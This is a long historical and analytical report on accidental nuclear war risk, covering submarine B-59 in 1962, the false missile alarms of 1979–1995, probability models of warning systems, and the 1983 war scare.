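Four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic for Cuba on 1 October, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The US Navy, which did not know about these torpedoes, had orders to make Soviet submarines surface and identify themselves. On 24 October, Washington sent Moscow a description of the signal to surface, four or five harmless explosive charges. The submarine captains later said they never received this message, according to National Security Archive (2012). Peace News, a British magazine, states that one of the submarines, B-59, did receive it.

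American ships surrounded the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October. Its batteries were nearly flat, the temperature on board was between 45 and 60 °C, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow. The best-known account of what followed is the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. Orlov, who led the radio intercept team on board, recalled that after about four hours of explosions, Savitsky ordered the officer in charge of the nuclear torpedo to make it ready, shouting that war might already have started. Savitsky then consulted the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface.

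Arkhipov is known to have spoken publicly about the incident only once, in Moscow in 1997. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he places the danger after B-59 had surfaced. American aircraft flew 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, fired past it and blinded the men there with searchlights. Arkhipov said that Savitsky could have ordered an emergency dive on instinct, and that once they were under water nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been shooting at the submarine or around it. He did not mention his own role, and he mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline.

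Other submariners later added details, which National Security Archive and Peace News report.

| Witness | Position | When Savitsky gave the order | What stopped him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlov | On board, but not on the conning tower | Under water | He calmed down after consulting two officers |
| Arkhipov | On the conning tower | Mentions only a dive that he could have ordered, on the surface | His sight returned and he saw that the aircraft was firing past |
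| Ryurik Ketov | Captain of another submarine | On the surface | A signals officer blocked the stairway, and Arkhipov called him back |
| Anatoly Leonenko, a torpedo officer | On board, but not on the conning tower | Under water, then again on the surface | Arkhipov saw an American ship signalling an apology and stopped the preparations |

Most of these accounts agree that Savitsky ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In 2002 the captains of the other submarines did not believe this, according to *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002). But one of them, Ketov, said in an interview ten years later that Savitsky had given the order.

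The witnesses disagree more about how far the order got. Ketov says it never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo. Leonenko says Savitsky reached the control room and gave the order, and that the crew later closed the torpedo tube doors. Leonenko was better placed to know, but Peace News takes his account second-hand from a book by Plokhy.

It is also unclear whose consent Savitsky needed. Orlov mentions only a consultation, though in some popular versions three officers vote and Arkhipov casts a veto. The captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedo if an American attack holed the hull, and no witness says that this happened to B-59. The captain of B-130, another of the submarines, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedo tubes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer guarding the weapon told him that he could not arm it without permission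 from headquarters. The captain later said he had never intended to fire.

All of this testimony was given at least thirty years after the event. A draft report that the captains wrote in December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59, and Arkhipov, who probably drafted it, was still angry in 1997 that a newspaper had revealed the story. The evidence that Savitsky gave an order in fear or anger is fairly good, but there is much weaker evidence that the crew came within moments of firing. Orlov thought the greater danger was an accident involving exhausted men and failing machinery.

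### Why a well-run alert produced more errors

The alert created more chances for an accident. SAC kept 65 bombers in the air, more than five times its usual number in the early 1960s. SAC's record of airborne alert gives an estimated rate of one accident in 9,000 day-long missions. At that rate, a month with 65 bombers in the air carried about a one-in-five chance of an accident with hydrogen bombs, compared with one in 25 for twelve bombers. SAC had no such accident that month, although an F-106 fighter carrying a nuclear warhead crash-landed in Indiana. The fighters at Volk Field were there because the air force had spread them out to survive a missile attack. The dispersal plan, described in Air Defense Command's *Interceptor Dispersal*, assumed that crews would have 15 minutes or less to get airborne, which left little time to learn that the intruder was a bear.

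An alert also makes a mishap look more like an attack, even to someone who reasons well. Suppose a warning device always detects an attack and gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to one in a hundred, the same alarm has a 91 per cent chance of being real. An officer who knew that the crisis had also made false alarms ten times as common would put the chance at about 50 per cent. Few officers could have known about such an increase in 1962, because no one had run such an alert before.

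Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy on 28 October that, with everything at combat readiness, his forces could easily have taken Maultsby's aircraft for a nuclear bomber. According to the journalist Michael Dobbs, writing for HistoryNet, a truck fell into a ravine at night while Soviet troops were moving nuclear cruise missiles towards the American base at Guantanamo, and others in the convoy thought they were under attack.

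The crisis also took up the attention people needed to catch mistakes. Maultsby's commander was busy with Anderson's disappearance and did not know Maultsby had gone to the Pole until SAC headquarters telephoned to ask why he had an aircraft over Russia. Pliyev was asleep or resting when his deputies needed him. The demands of the crisis also caused the missing satellite notice at Moorestown.

Better work would have prevented some of these incidents. A correctly wired alarm at Volk Field would have warned only of sabotage, and the radar operators would have avoided their mistake if they had known about the satellite. Grechko disobeyed an order when he had the missiles fired, but the men who fired them were following orders.

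At Vandenberg, however, the crew launched the correct missile on the scheduled day. The F-102s over Alaska carried nuclear missiles because DEFCON 3 procedure required it. The destroyers around B-59 used the surfacing signal that Washington had announced, and Arkhipov recognised their pursuit as an established American tactic called "hunt to exhaustion". More skilled units would have done the same things, perhaps faster. To prevent the incidents, someone would have had to review the routine operations already under way and ask which ones a frightened rival might misread. Maultsby's flight is partly another example of this problem. His navigation failed in conditions that would have troubled any pilot, but he was near the Soviet Union because nobody had thought to postpone the mission.

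### Luck or caution?

Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world". On this view, the two governments survived because the right people happened to be in the right places. Dobbs argues that the greatest risk came from incidents such as Maultsby's flight, because neither leader fully controlled his own forces. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, found that bad communications and faulty equipment might more than once have led Soviet captains to consider using nuclear torpedoes.

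The opposing view is that an incident could lead to war only if Kennedy or Khrushchev chose to respond with force, and both were determined not to. Kennedy had read Tuchman's *The Guns of August* and did not want to repeat the mistakes it described. According to Wright, Khrushchev kept his forces from answering the American alert with one of their own. After Kennedy announced the blockade, the Soviet navy also recalled a submarine that carried two nuclear torpedoes and had orders to defend Soviet transport ships.

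Anderson's death is the best evidence for this view, because it shows how the leaders responded to an error that no one else had stopped. The incident seems to have brought a settlement closer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had already recommended bombing the missile sites, and Kennedy called the shooting an escalation, but that evening he offered the secret deal over Turkey. Khrushchev was alarmed that an officer in Cuba had fired without his approval, and Plokhy thinks this helped persuade him to accept.

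A nuclear explosion at sea would have been harder for the leaders to contain. Burr and Blanton expect that the United States would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons, and American aircraft carriers had nuclear depth charges on board. There were also 98 short-range nuclear weapons in Cuba that American intelligence did not know about. Khrushchev had reserved the decision to use them for himself, but they had no electronic locks, and contact between Moscow and Havana was unreliable. His caution would not have stopped a captain or major who fired without asking. Kennedy's patience was also limited, since his brother warned the Soviet ambassador that American aircraft would shoot back if the attacks on them continued. The leaders would therefore probably have contained any single incident that left them time to think, but their caution offered less protection against the firing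 of a nuclear weapon or a series of deaths.

The absence of war does little to settle the argument. If each of the six incidents had independently carried a one-in-ten chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all six would still have been 53 per cent. If each had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance, it would have been 99.4 per cent, which is less than twice as high.

Russian archives may hold better evidence, but their records of the submarine operation are still secret. Written firing orders and technical descriptions of the torpedo could establish whether Savitsky was physically able to fire it alone. If he needed a code or key that he did not have, Arkhipov's presence mattered less than Blanton thought. The case for luck becomes much stronger if he needed nothing and the torpedo officer had begun to obey him. American plans for responding to the loss of a ship would help show whether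 Kennedy's caution could have controlled what happened next. Historians could also compare crises and count how often leaders held back after an error had already killed someone. Many such crises would strengthen the case for caution, but errors stopped only by a chance intervention would provide little evidence of what the leaders would have done.

### What the two sides changed

The American air defence command changed its klaxon system so that a sabotage alarm could not again sound like an attack. During the crisis Kennedy and Khrushchev had communicated slowly, through letters, meetings with ambassadors and public broadcasts by Radio Moscow. In 1963 the two governments set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow, to speed up their exchanges. The hotline did not exist during the crisis, although an American general later recalled that McNamara, on hearing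 of Maultsby's flight, had shouted that the president must get on it.

The hotline lets a leader explain a stray aircraft before the other side reacts, which lowers the chance that an uncaught error leads to war. But it helps only if the leader knows about the error. Kennedy heard of Maultsby's flight only after the aircraft had left Soviet airspace, and he did not know about the Vandenberg launch at the time. A hotline would not have helped Savitsky either, since he could not reach his own headquarters.

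The navies worked to improve their performance. According to Arkhipov, Soviet engineers fixed the faults the submarines had suffered in warm water, and the class became the mainstay of Soviet patrols. The United States and its allies practised hunting submarines more often, holding seven major exercises in September and October 1963 alone.

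## False warnings of missile attack, 1979–1995

Leaders could use the 1963 hotline to ask for an explanation only if they had time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the Soviet Union and the United States, and a missile from a submarine off the coast takes less. In that time officers must detect the launch, judge whether the report is true and tell a leader, who may have to decide whether to fire back. Four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 are the best-known tests of whether officers could do this in time.

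### Satellites, radars and conferences

Hart and Goldwater investigated the American warning system's failures for the Senate Armed Services Committee and described how the system worked in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor shortly after launch. Ground radars later track the missile itself, within minutes if it came from a submarine and several minutes after that if it came from Soviet territory. Because the two kinds of sensor detect different physical effects, something that causes a false alarm in one will probably not cause one in the other. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). No warning satellites were in service then to check the report.

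By 1979 four command posts received warnings: the Pentagon, its alternate post in Maryland, SAC, and the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters inside a mountain in Colorado. The satellites and the newest submarine-watching radars sent their data to all four. The other radars reported only to NORAD, whose computers analysed all the data and passed the results on. An officer at SAC could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with some of the original data.

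Officers settled doubtful reports in conference calls at three levels. A missile display conference connected the duty officers. A threat assessment conference brought in senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and started measures to protect bombers and command aircraft. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater published the official counts:

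| Type of conference | 1979 | January–June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack | 0 | 0 |

Most of the routine conferences, almost seven a day, were held because satellites sensitive enough to detect every launch also react to other sources of heat. NORAD officials thought that faults in computers and communications, a separate problem, produced false information two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records before June 1980.

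Two of the four threat assessment conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979, a radar in Oregon mistook a rocket body falling out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union test-fired four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon (Odom, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, 1980). *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at GAO, concluded that such errors could happen again because no design covers every exception. It considered the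 other two failures, in November 1979 and June 1980, preventable.

### The minutes available

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after a report of incoming missiles but before any of them land. The main argument for it is that missiles in silos cannot move, so a state that waits may lose them. According to the National Security Archive, American planners also wanted to hit "time urgent" targets, such as air bases and command centres, as soon as possible after a warning.

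The satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' warning of an attack from Soviet territory. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven of those minutes to order retaliation, with the rest needed for assessment, communication and the launch procedure. The radars built in the early 1960s gave only about 15 minutes' warning, so a president who waited for them to confirm the satellite warning would have let about half the flight time pass. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, argued that the practice of checking satellite warnings against radar was weakened when American war plans added an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s. Earlier plans had relied more on confirmation that an attack was in progress or had already happened.

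Responding to a false warning with bombers is less dangerous, since they can start their engines, and even take off, without committing anyone to war. But *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980), a memo from the defence secretary to Carter, explained that the bomber force had also become more sensitive to false alarms. SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to get the ones on the ground ready at any sign of missiles, however doubtful.

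In the 1980s the Soviet Union developed another answer to the shortage of time, a semi-automatic system called Perimeter. If the command lost contact with its leaders and nuclear explosions had occurred, a few officers in a deep bunker could send launch orders by rocket. Leaders who trusted the system could wait out a doubtful warning, because their deaths would not prevent retaliation. Blair was still uneasy about it, because it left the launch to a few people and a great deal of automation.

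### A simulated attack on a live display

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's screens showed a mass Soviet attack. Technicians had been testing new software with a simulated war, and the simulation had reached the operational system. *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), by Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, contains Defence Secretary Harold Brown's report to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but the satellites and radars were working normally and showed none. Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, who received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction in less than a minute. A threat assessment conference dismissed the attack within six minutes of the first alarm. By then fighters were taking off, as was the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, although he was not aboard.

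The simulation included false reports from both satellites and radars, according to Smith's article *Test Control Flight keeps defense exercises from becoming reality* on a US Space Force website. Anyone who relied on NORAD's screen alone would have seen the two kinds of sensor agree. Cross-checking worked that morning only because some of the data also travelled by another route.

Accounts differ on how long the alarm lasted and how forces responded. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says that NORAD took eight minutes, not six, to become confident that there was no attack. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces went on higher alert. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that the launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning, which does not necessarily contradict him. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for arms control, does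 contradict him, stating that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he was also preparing points for Congress and the press. Bomber crews certainly went to their aircraft during the alarms of June 1980, so later writers may have confused the incidents.

The most famous story about the false alarm of November 1979 may describe one in June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning with news of about 250 missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. He had not woken his wife, because he thought that everyone would be dead in half an hour. The National Security Archive (2012) and UPI (2019) place the call in November 1979. But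 PBS puts the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, dates the call to June 1980. June fits the time and the numbers better, because the alarm of 3 June began at 2:26 a.m. in Washington and the fault behind it turned zeros into twos, which could produce a figure such as 2,200. But Gates's account, which he had second-hand from Brzezinski, also mentions exercise tapes, and these fit only November.

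Nobody established how the test data reached the display, although newspapers reported that a technician had loaded the wrong tape. NORAD's commander could not say whether a person or a computer had made the error, and engineers could not reproduce it. NORAD had recognised the danger of testing on the live system and asked for a separate computer, but its superiors refused for lack of money. After the alarm, it got a $16 million test centre in another building. This counts against the optimists, because the alarm happened even though the people who ran the system knew of the hazard and how to remove it.

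Officials then overestimated how well they had fixed the problem. Brown assured Carter that new rules on connecting the test computer had made a repeat impossible. A document published by the National Security Archive describes another test of the same computer system, supervised by a general, in which an operator's mistake caused a satellite station in Australia to transmit test data as real. The testers recognised the error. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm had been "fraught with a tremendous danger", and Washington replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser on Soviet affairs, complained of complacency about false alerts.

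### The chip that wrote twos

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that its lines were open. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent circuit in a communications device began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines and, eighteen seconds later, more. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had seen nothing and had no screen showing what it was sending out. SAC's controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines.

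The pattern did not fit a real attack. Totals jumped to figures such as 200 and 2,000, according to talking points in the National Security Archive, and different posts saw different numbers at different times. The sensors showed no missiles. Brown told Carter that officers recognised the error within two or three minutes.

The Pentagon's duty officer then called a threat assessment conference to end the incident by letting everyone know there was no attack. But such a conference automatically required command aircraft to prepare to take off, and one in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

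Three days later NORAD ran its equipment in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false attack appeared again. SAC's crews started their engines a second time. GAO counts a fifth threat assessment conference that day, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written the same afternoon, states that officers contained the alarm without convening one. So Hart and Goldwater's total of four is probably right.

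NORAD changed the format of the line checks and installed a display of its outgoing messages. The Joint Chiefs ordered forces not to move on computer-generated data unless the sensors themselves confirmed the threat, according to a Pacific Command history in the National Security Archive. This rule guards against false alarms but slows the response somewhat. Officers had seemed confused after deciding that the data were false, and Senators Hart and Goldwater also asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began amid such errors.

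The two senators insisted that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the faulty data correctly and many more steps were needed between starting engines and flying a mission. GAO officials testified in 1985 that forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions", but they were referring to a hasty alert rather than a nuclear strike. Brown said publicly that he was confident human safeguards would catch every false alert, but he also told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. Investigators could not make the suspect chip fail again, which evidently surprised Carter. GAO found in 1985 that false events were still occurring.

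Sagan thought the same errors could have had worse results during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. American alerts could also alarm the Soviets. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to one, a Pentagon official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

### Petrov and the satellite alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Soviet leaders at the time feared an American surprise attack. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the report was true. He told them it was a false alarm.

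Petrov later explained to the journalist David Hoffman that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. He also knew that the warning system was new and had faults. Ground radars could not yet have detected missiles beyond the horizon, so he had no second kind of sensor to consult when he made his report. The radars detected nothing in the following minutes, which supported his judgment only after he had made it.

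Soviet investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflected from high clouds. The satellites viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a rising missile would stand out against dark space. Engineers had chosen this angle partly to avoid reflections from the ground. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the clouds and the satellite briefly lined up in a way that still produced a false signal.

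Petrov's influence on the outcome is uncertain. He could not launch anything himself. If he had reported a real attack, the general staff would still have had to convince the leadership, which might have waited for radar confirmation. The Russian government later maintained that no single officer or sensor could have caused a launch. But his superiors would have received a confirmed warning from the officer best placed to judge it, and would have had only minutes to disagree. Most of the details come from interviews he gave in the 1990s and later, and the Soviet records that might confirm or contradict them remain closed.

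Petrov resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, partly because he thought the satellite warning system was poor. An officer with the same judgement and a better system would have had less reason to doubt it. Petrov also reasoned that a real attack would involve more missiles than the system had reported, but an attacker might deliberately begin with a single missile.

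### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a Black Brant XII research rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was bigger than the rockets that usually flew from there, and on Russian radar its climb resembled that of an American Trident missile fired from a submarine. Russian officers considered the possibility that it was the start of an attack, since one nuclear explosion high above the atmosphere could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger strike.

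The radar had correctly detected a large rocket. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. The warning went up the chain of command and activated the briefcases that connect the Russian president, defence minister and chief of the general staff. After tracking the rocket for several minutes, officers could see that it was not heading for Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen.

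President Boris Yeltsin announced the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. If this is accurate, the alarm reached a national leader, unlike the missile warnings that led to the American conferences of 1979 and 1980. Sceptics point out that relations with Washington were good and that no missiles had left American silos, so Yeltsin had good reasons to doubt an attack even if he did use the briefcase. He was also fighting an unpopular war in Chechnya and may have welcomed a chance to look vigilant. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow for sharing warning data, but it never opened.

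### Better sensors and more believable alarms

The value of a better warning system depends on what people do with its alarms. In the Cuban example, the warning device's accuracy stayed fixed while the danger of war varied. Now suppose the chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, the system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and engineers reduce its rate of false alarms.

In 100 million such days there would be 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. With one false alarm per 1,000 days, there would also be 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would be right 99 times in 100,099, or about 0.1 per cent of the time. With one false alarm per 100,000 days, it would be right 99 times in 1,099, or about 9 per cent. If tension raises the daily chance of attack to one in 10,000, the figures change again:

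| False alarms | Alarm is right on a calm day | Alarm is right on a tense day |
|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 days | 0.1% | 9% |
| One per 100,000 days | 9% | 91% |

The better system produces a hundredth as many false alarms, but each is more believable. The risk of a mistaken launch is the number of false alarms multiplied by the chance that leaders act on one, so it rises only if that chance grows more than a hundredfold. If leaders used to act on one false alarm in 10,000 and now act on one in 1,000, the risk still falls to a tenth of what it was. If their willingness to act rises in proportion to the chance that the alarm is right, it grows 91-fold, and the risk falls by only 9%.

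Leaders who follow a fixed rule can end up worse off with a better warning system. If they launch whenever they think an attack is more likely than not, they never launch on an alarm from the poor system, but on a tense day they launch on every alarm from the good one, including the false ones. They can avoid this if they have a second-strike capability, because even a 91 per cent chance of attack is then no reason to fire before the missiles land.

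Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree makes an alarm much more likely to be real if their errors are independent. If each gives one false alarm per 1,000 days and officers require both, false alarms fall to one in a million days, while detection falls only to 98 per cent. On a calm day, a confirmed alarm would then be as likely to be true as false. The calculation no longer holds if a single fault, such as simulated data on a shared display, affects both reports.

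### From false alarms to an annual risk

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates how often a false alarm would lead to war. The paper calls such a war inadvertent, while this report calls it accidental. Its model is a fault tree, a diagram that divides an unwanted event into the steps it requires. In the model, serious false alarms and crises occur at random at some average rate. Each alarm has some chance of still being taken for a real attack after it is assessed. Leaders then have some chance of launching in response, which depends on whether the countries are in a crisis. Where the evidence was thin, the researchers used ranges instead of single values.

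Their results range from about 0.001 per cent to about 7 per cent a year, a factor of 7,000. The lowest result comes from a version in which a false alarm can cause a war only during a crisis.

The American counts show why a model of this kind cannot be more precise. In the eighteen months to June 1980 there were 147 display conferences about possible threats and four threat assessment conferences, or 2.7 of the latter a year. Everything after that is a guess, because no alarm went further. Four conferences that all stopped short of the president can exclude, at 95 per cent confidence, only a chance above 53 per cent that the next one would reach him. With invented values for the last two steps, the American rate gives:

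| Chance that a threat assessment conference reaches the president | Chance that he then launches | Mistaken launches per 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.003 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.3 |
| 30% | 10% | 8 |

All three rows are consistent with the counts, but the model is still useful for comparing remedies. Halving the rate of serious false alarms halves the risk in every row if the chances in the other two columns stay the same. The Bayesian example shows why they might not.

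### What survival can prove

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and no accidental nuclear war has happened in the 77 years since. If the annual risk p has been constant and independent from year to year, the chance of 77 years without such a war is (1 − p)^77. That chance is 5 per cent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/77), or about 3.8 per cent. The record is therefore compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with any constant risk up to 3.8 per cent a year.

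| Constant annual risk | Chance of 77 years without a war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 2% | 21% |
| 3.8% | 5% |

Someone who thought, before looking at the record, that the annual risk of war was equally likely to be 0.1 or 1 per cent should now favour the lower figure by only two to one. A risk of 1 per cent a year would make a war in the next century more likely than not.

The risk has certainly not been constant. In 1949 neither side had missiles that could cross an ocean. Counting only from 1979, by which time launch under attack was part of American planning, raises the limit to 6.2 per cent. The record also limits only the total risk over the whole period, not the risk in any single year. If one year had carried an even chance of war and the other 76 had carried none, there would still have been a 50 per cent chance of no war.

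The lack of an accidental nuclear war so far may also be misleading evidence, because nobody can study a world that did not survive. Suppose that such a war leaves no historians, and that 1,000 worlds face an annual risk of 5 per cent while another 1,000 face a risk of 0.1 per cent. After 77 years, about 19 of the more dangerous worlds and 926 of the safer ones remain, and historians in all of them find the same clean record. If we are equally likely to be in any surviving world, we are probably in a safer one, and the usual calculation is valid. If we must take our survival as given, because we could not have observed anything else, the clean record does not help us tell which kind of world we are in. Philosophers disagree about which way to reason. The bias is weaker than in this example, since most accidental nuclear wars would probably leave somebody to record them.

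False alarms are better evidence about the risk of accidental nuclear war than the fact that none has happened, because they are common enough to count. They also test the people and procedures meant to catch errors, and in all four cases somebody did catch the error. But none of the four coincided with a confrontation like the one over Cuba. Ordinary political conditions in 1979, 1980 and 1995 made it easier for officers to dismiss an attack. Even in 1983, a much tenser year, Petrov faced no ultimatum or blockade that would have made an attack with five missiles plausible. These alarms therefore leave open the most important question, which is how well the same checks would work when leaders already expect an attack.

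## The 1983 war scare: how one side's strength alarms the other

Six weeks after Petrov's alarm, NATO staffs in Western Europe rehearsed the start of a nuclear war in an exercise called Able Archer 83, while Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland armed some of their aircraft. Historians still disagree about whether anyone in Moscow feared a real attack. Any danger came largely from American weapons that were becoming good enough to make the Soviet Union doubt that its own would survive an attack. It did not come from incompetence, since no warning system failed during the exercise and no NATO crew misread an order.

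### Weapons that can destroy weapons

A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack for it to retaliate. Counterforce means attacking a rival's nuclear forces instead of its cities, and a state that does this well enough can eliminate the rival's second-strike capability.

Against missiles in silos, accuracy matters more than explosive power. A standard approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys a silo is

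1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

where R is the greatest distance at which the explosion still destroys the silo, and C is the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. If R and C are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If engineers halve C, it rises to 94 per cent. Without better aim, they would need a warhead eight times as powerful to get the same result, because R grows only with the cube root of the explosive power.

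Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, and each hits or misses independently:

| Accuracy | Silos left if every missile works | Silos left if one missile in ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| C equal to R | 250 | about 300 |
| C half of R | 4 | 24 |

Accuracy and reliability are forms of technical competence, and neither makes the attacker's own missiles more prone to accidents. But a state that expects only 4 of its 1,000 missiles to survive an attack has a strong reason to use its missiles before it loses them. It can prepare to fire on warning or even to strike first, let junior officers fire if the leaders are dead or out of reach, or automate part of the decision. Each of these makes a false alarm or a misread exercise more dangerous. In the four-factor formula, one side's skill raises the other side's r, the chance that an uncaught error leads to war.

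Submarines can restore the defender's confidence, but only while they stay hidden. Five submarines with 16 missiles each would add 80 missiles to those left in the silos. If the attacker has an independent 20 per cent chance of sinking each submarine, it has a 0.03 per cent chance of sinking all five. If better tracking raises its chance of sinking each one to 90 per cent, its chance of sinking all five rises to 59 per cent.

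### The balance as Moscow saw it

The Soviet Union kept most of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, so accurate American weapons threatened it more than accurate Soviet ones threatened the United States. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles (2020) used files from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to reconstruct what its officials expected. They thought that two new American missiles, the land-based MX and the submarine-launched Trident D-5, could destroy most Soviet missiles in a first strike. They expected the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that President Reagan proposed in March 1983, to stop the rest.

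None of these systems was in service in 1983. The MX arrived in 1986 and the D-5 in 1990, and the United States never built the shield. According to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official history, Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on the White House staff, judged in January 1984 that Soviet leaders were very nervous about a decisive shift in military power over the next five to ten years, but not overly nervous about war in the near future. Yuri Andropov, who became Soviet leader in 1982, had said something similar as head of the KGB, the Soviet security service. In 1981 he told his East German counterpart that the Americans wanted enough superiority to "declare checkmate against us without starting a war".

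The Pershing II missile was a more immediate threat, because deployment in West Germany was due to begin at the end of 1983. NATO had decided in 1979 to deploy it in response to a new Soviet missile, the RSD-10, which could reach all of Western Europe. A Pershing II could hit a command bunker in the western Soviet Union within minutes. Its official range of about 1,800 kilometres fell short of Moscow, but Soviet officials claimed that it threatened the capital. They feared a decapitating strike, which would kill the leaders or cut them off before they could order retaliation.

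The US Navy gave the Soviets another reason to worry about their submarines. In April 1983 about 40 ships and 300 aircraft exercised in the North Pacific, partly in waters where Soviet missile submarines patrolled. At least six of the aircraft flew over a Soviet base in the Kuril Islands in a mock bombing raid.

According to the CIA's *Warsaw Pact Military Perceptions of NATO Nuclear Initiation* (1986), Soviet doctrine held that the first massed nuclear strike could bring a decisive advantage. The assessment concluded that the Pershing II gave Moscow "an additional incentive" to strike first once NATO seemed about to use nuclear weapons, as quoted by the National Security Archive, which published it in November 2025. This is an American judgement, but it drew on secret Warsaw Pact writings.

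In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel that advises the White House, completed a secret review of the period. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) reports the review's findings that the Soviet Union cut the time it needed to launch a missile from a submarine to 20 minutes and, for the first time, gave nuclear-capable artillery to front-line troops facing NATO. Both changes made Soviet forces harder to disarm and left less time or fewer people between an error and a launch.

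### RYaN and Perimeter

RYaN, a Russian acronym for "nuclear missile attack", was an intelligence programme to detect Western preparations for a surprise attack. Soviet commanders remembered the German invasion of 1941, which had caught them unprepared. In February 1983 the KGB sent some of its foreign posts a list of signs to look for. A later list included full car parks at government buildings, large blood drives, museums sending away their collections and the mass slaughter of livestock.

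A search this wide will always find something. The final list, from 1986, had 292 signs. If each appeared for innocent reasons on one day in a hundred, an ordinary day would produce about three of them. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, said that KGB posts had to report alarming information even if they did not believe it. Diligent officers could therefore increase Moscow's fear without lying.

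The advisory board considered RYaN a major reason for Soviet fears during Able Archer. The board described a computer model with 40,000 weighted factors, which by 1984 put Soviet power at only 45 per cent of American power. Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project. In October 1983 the KGB's head of foreign intelligence told his East German colleagues that the central decisions about it had not yet been made, and many officials doubted that computers could do the job. The Warsaw Pact files are the better evidence on this point because they record what the people running the programme told each other at the time. They make it unlikely that leaders would have launched missiles on the basis of RYaN's output, but they do not rule out that its questions spread alarm.

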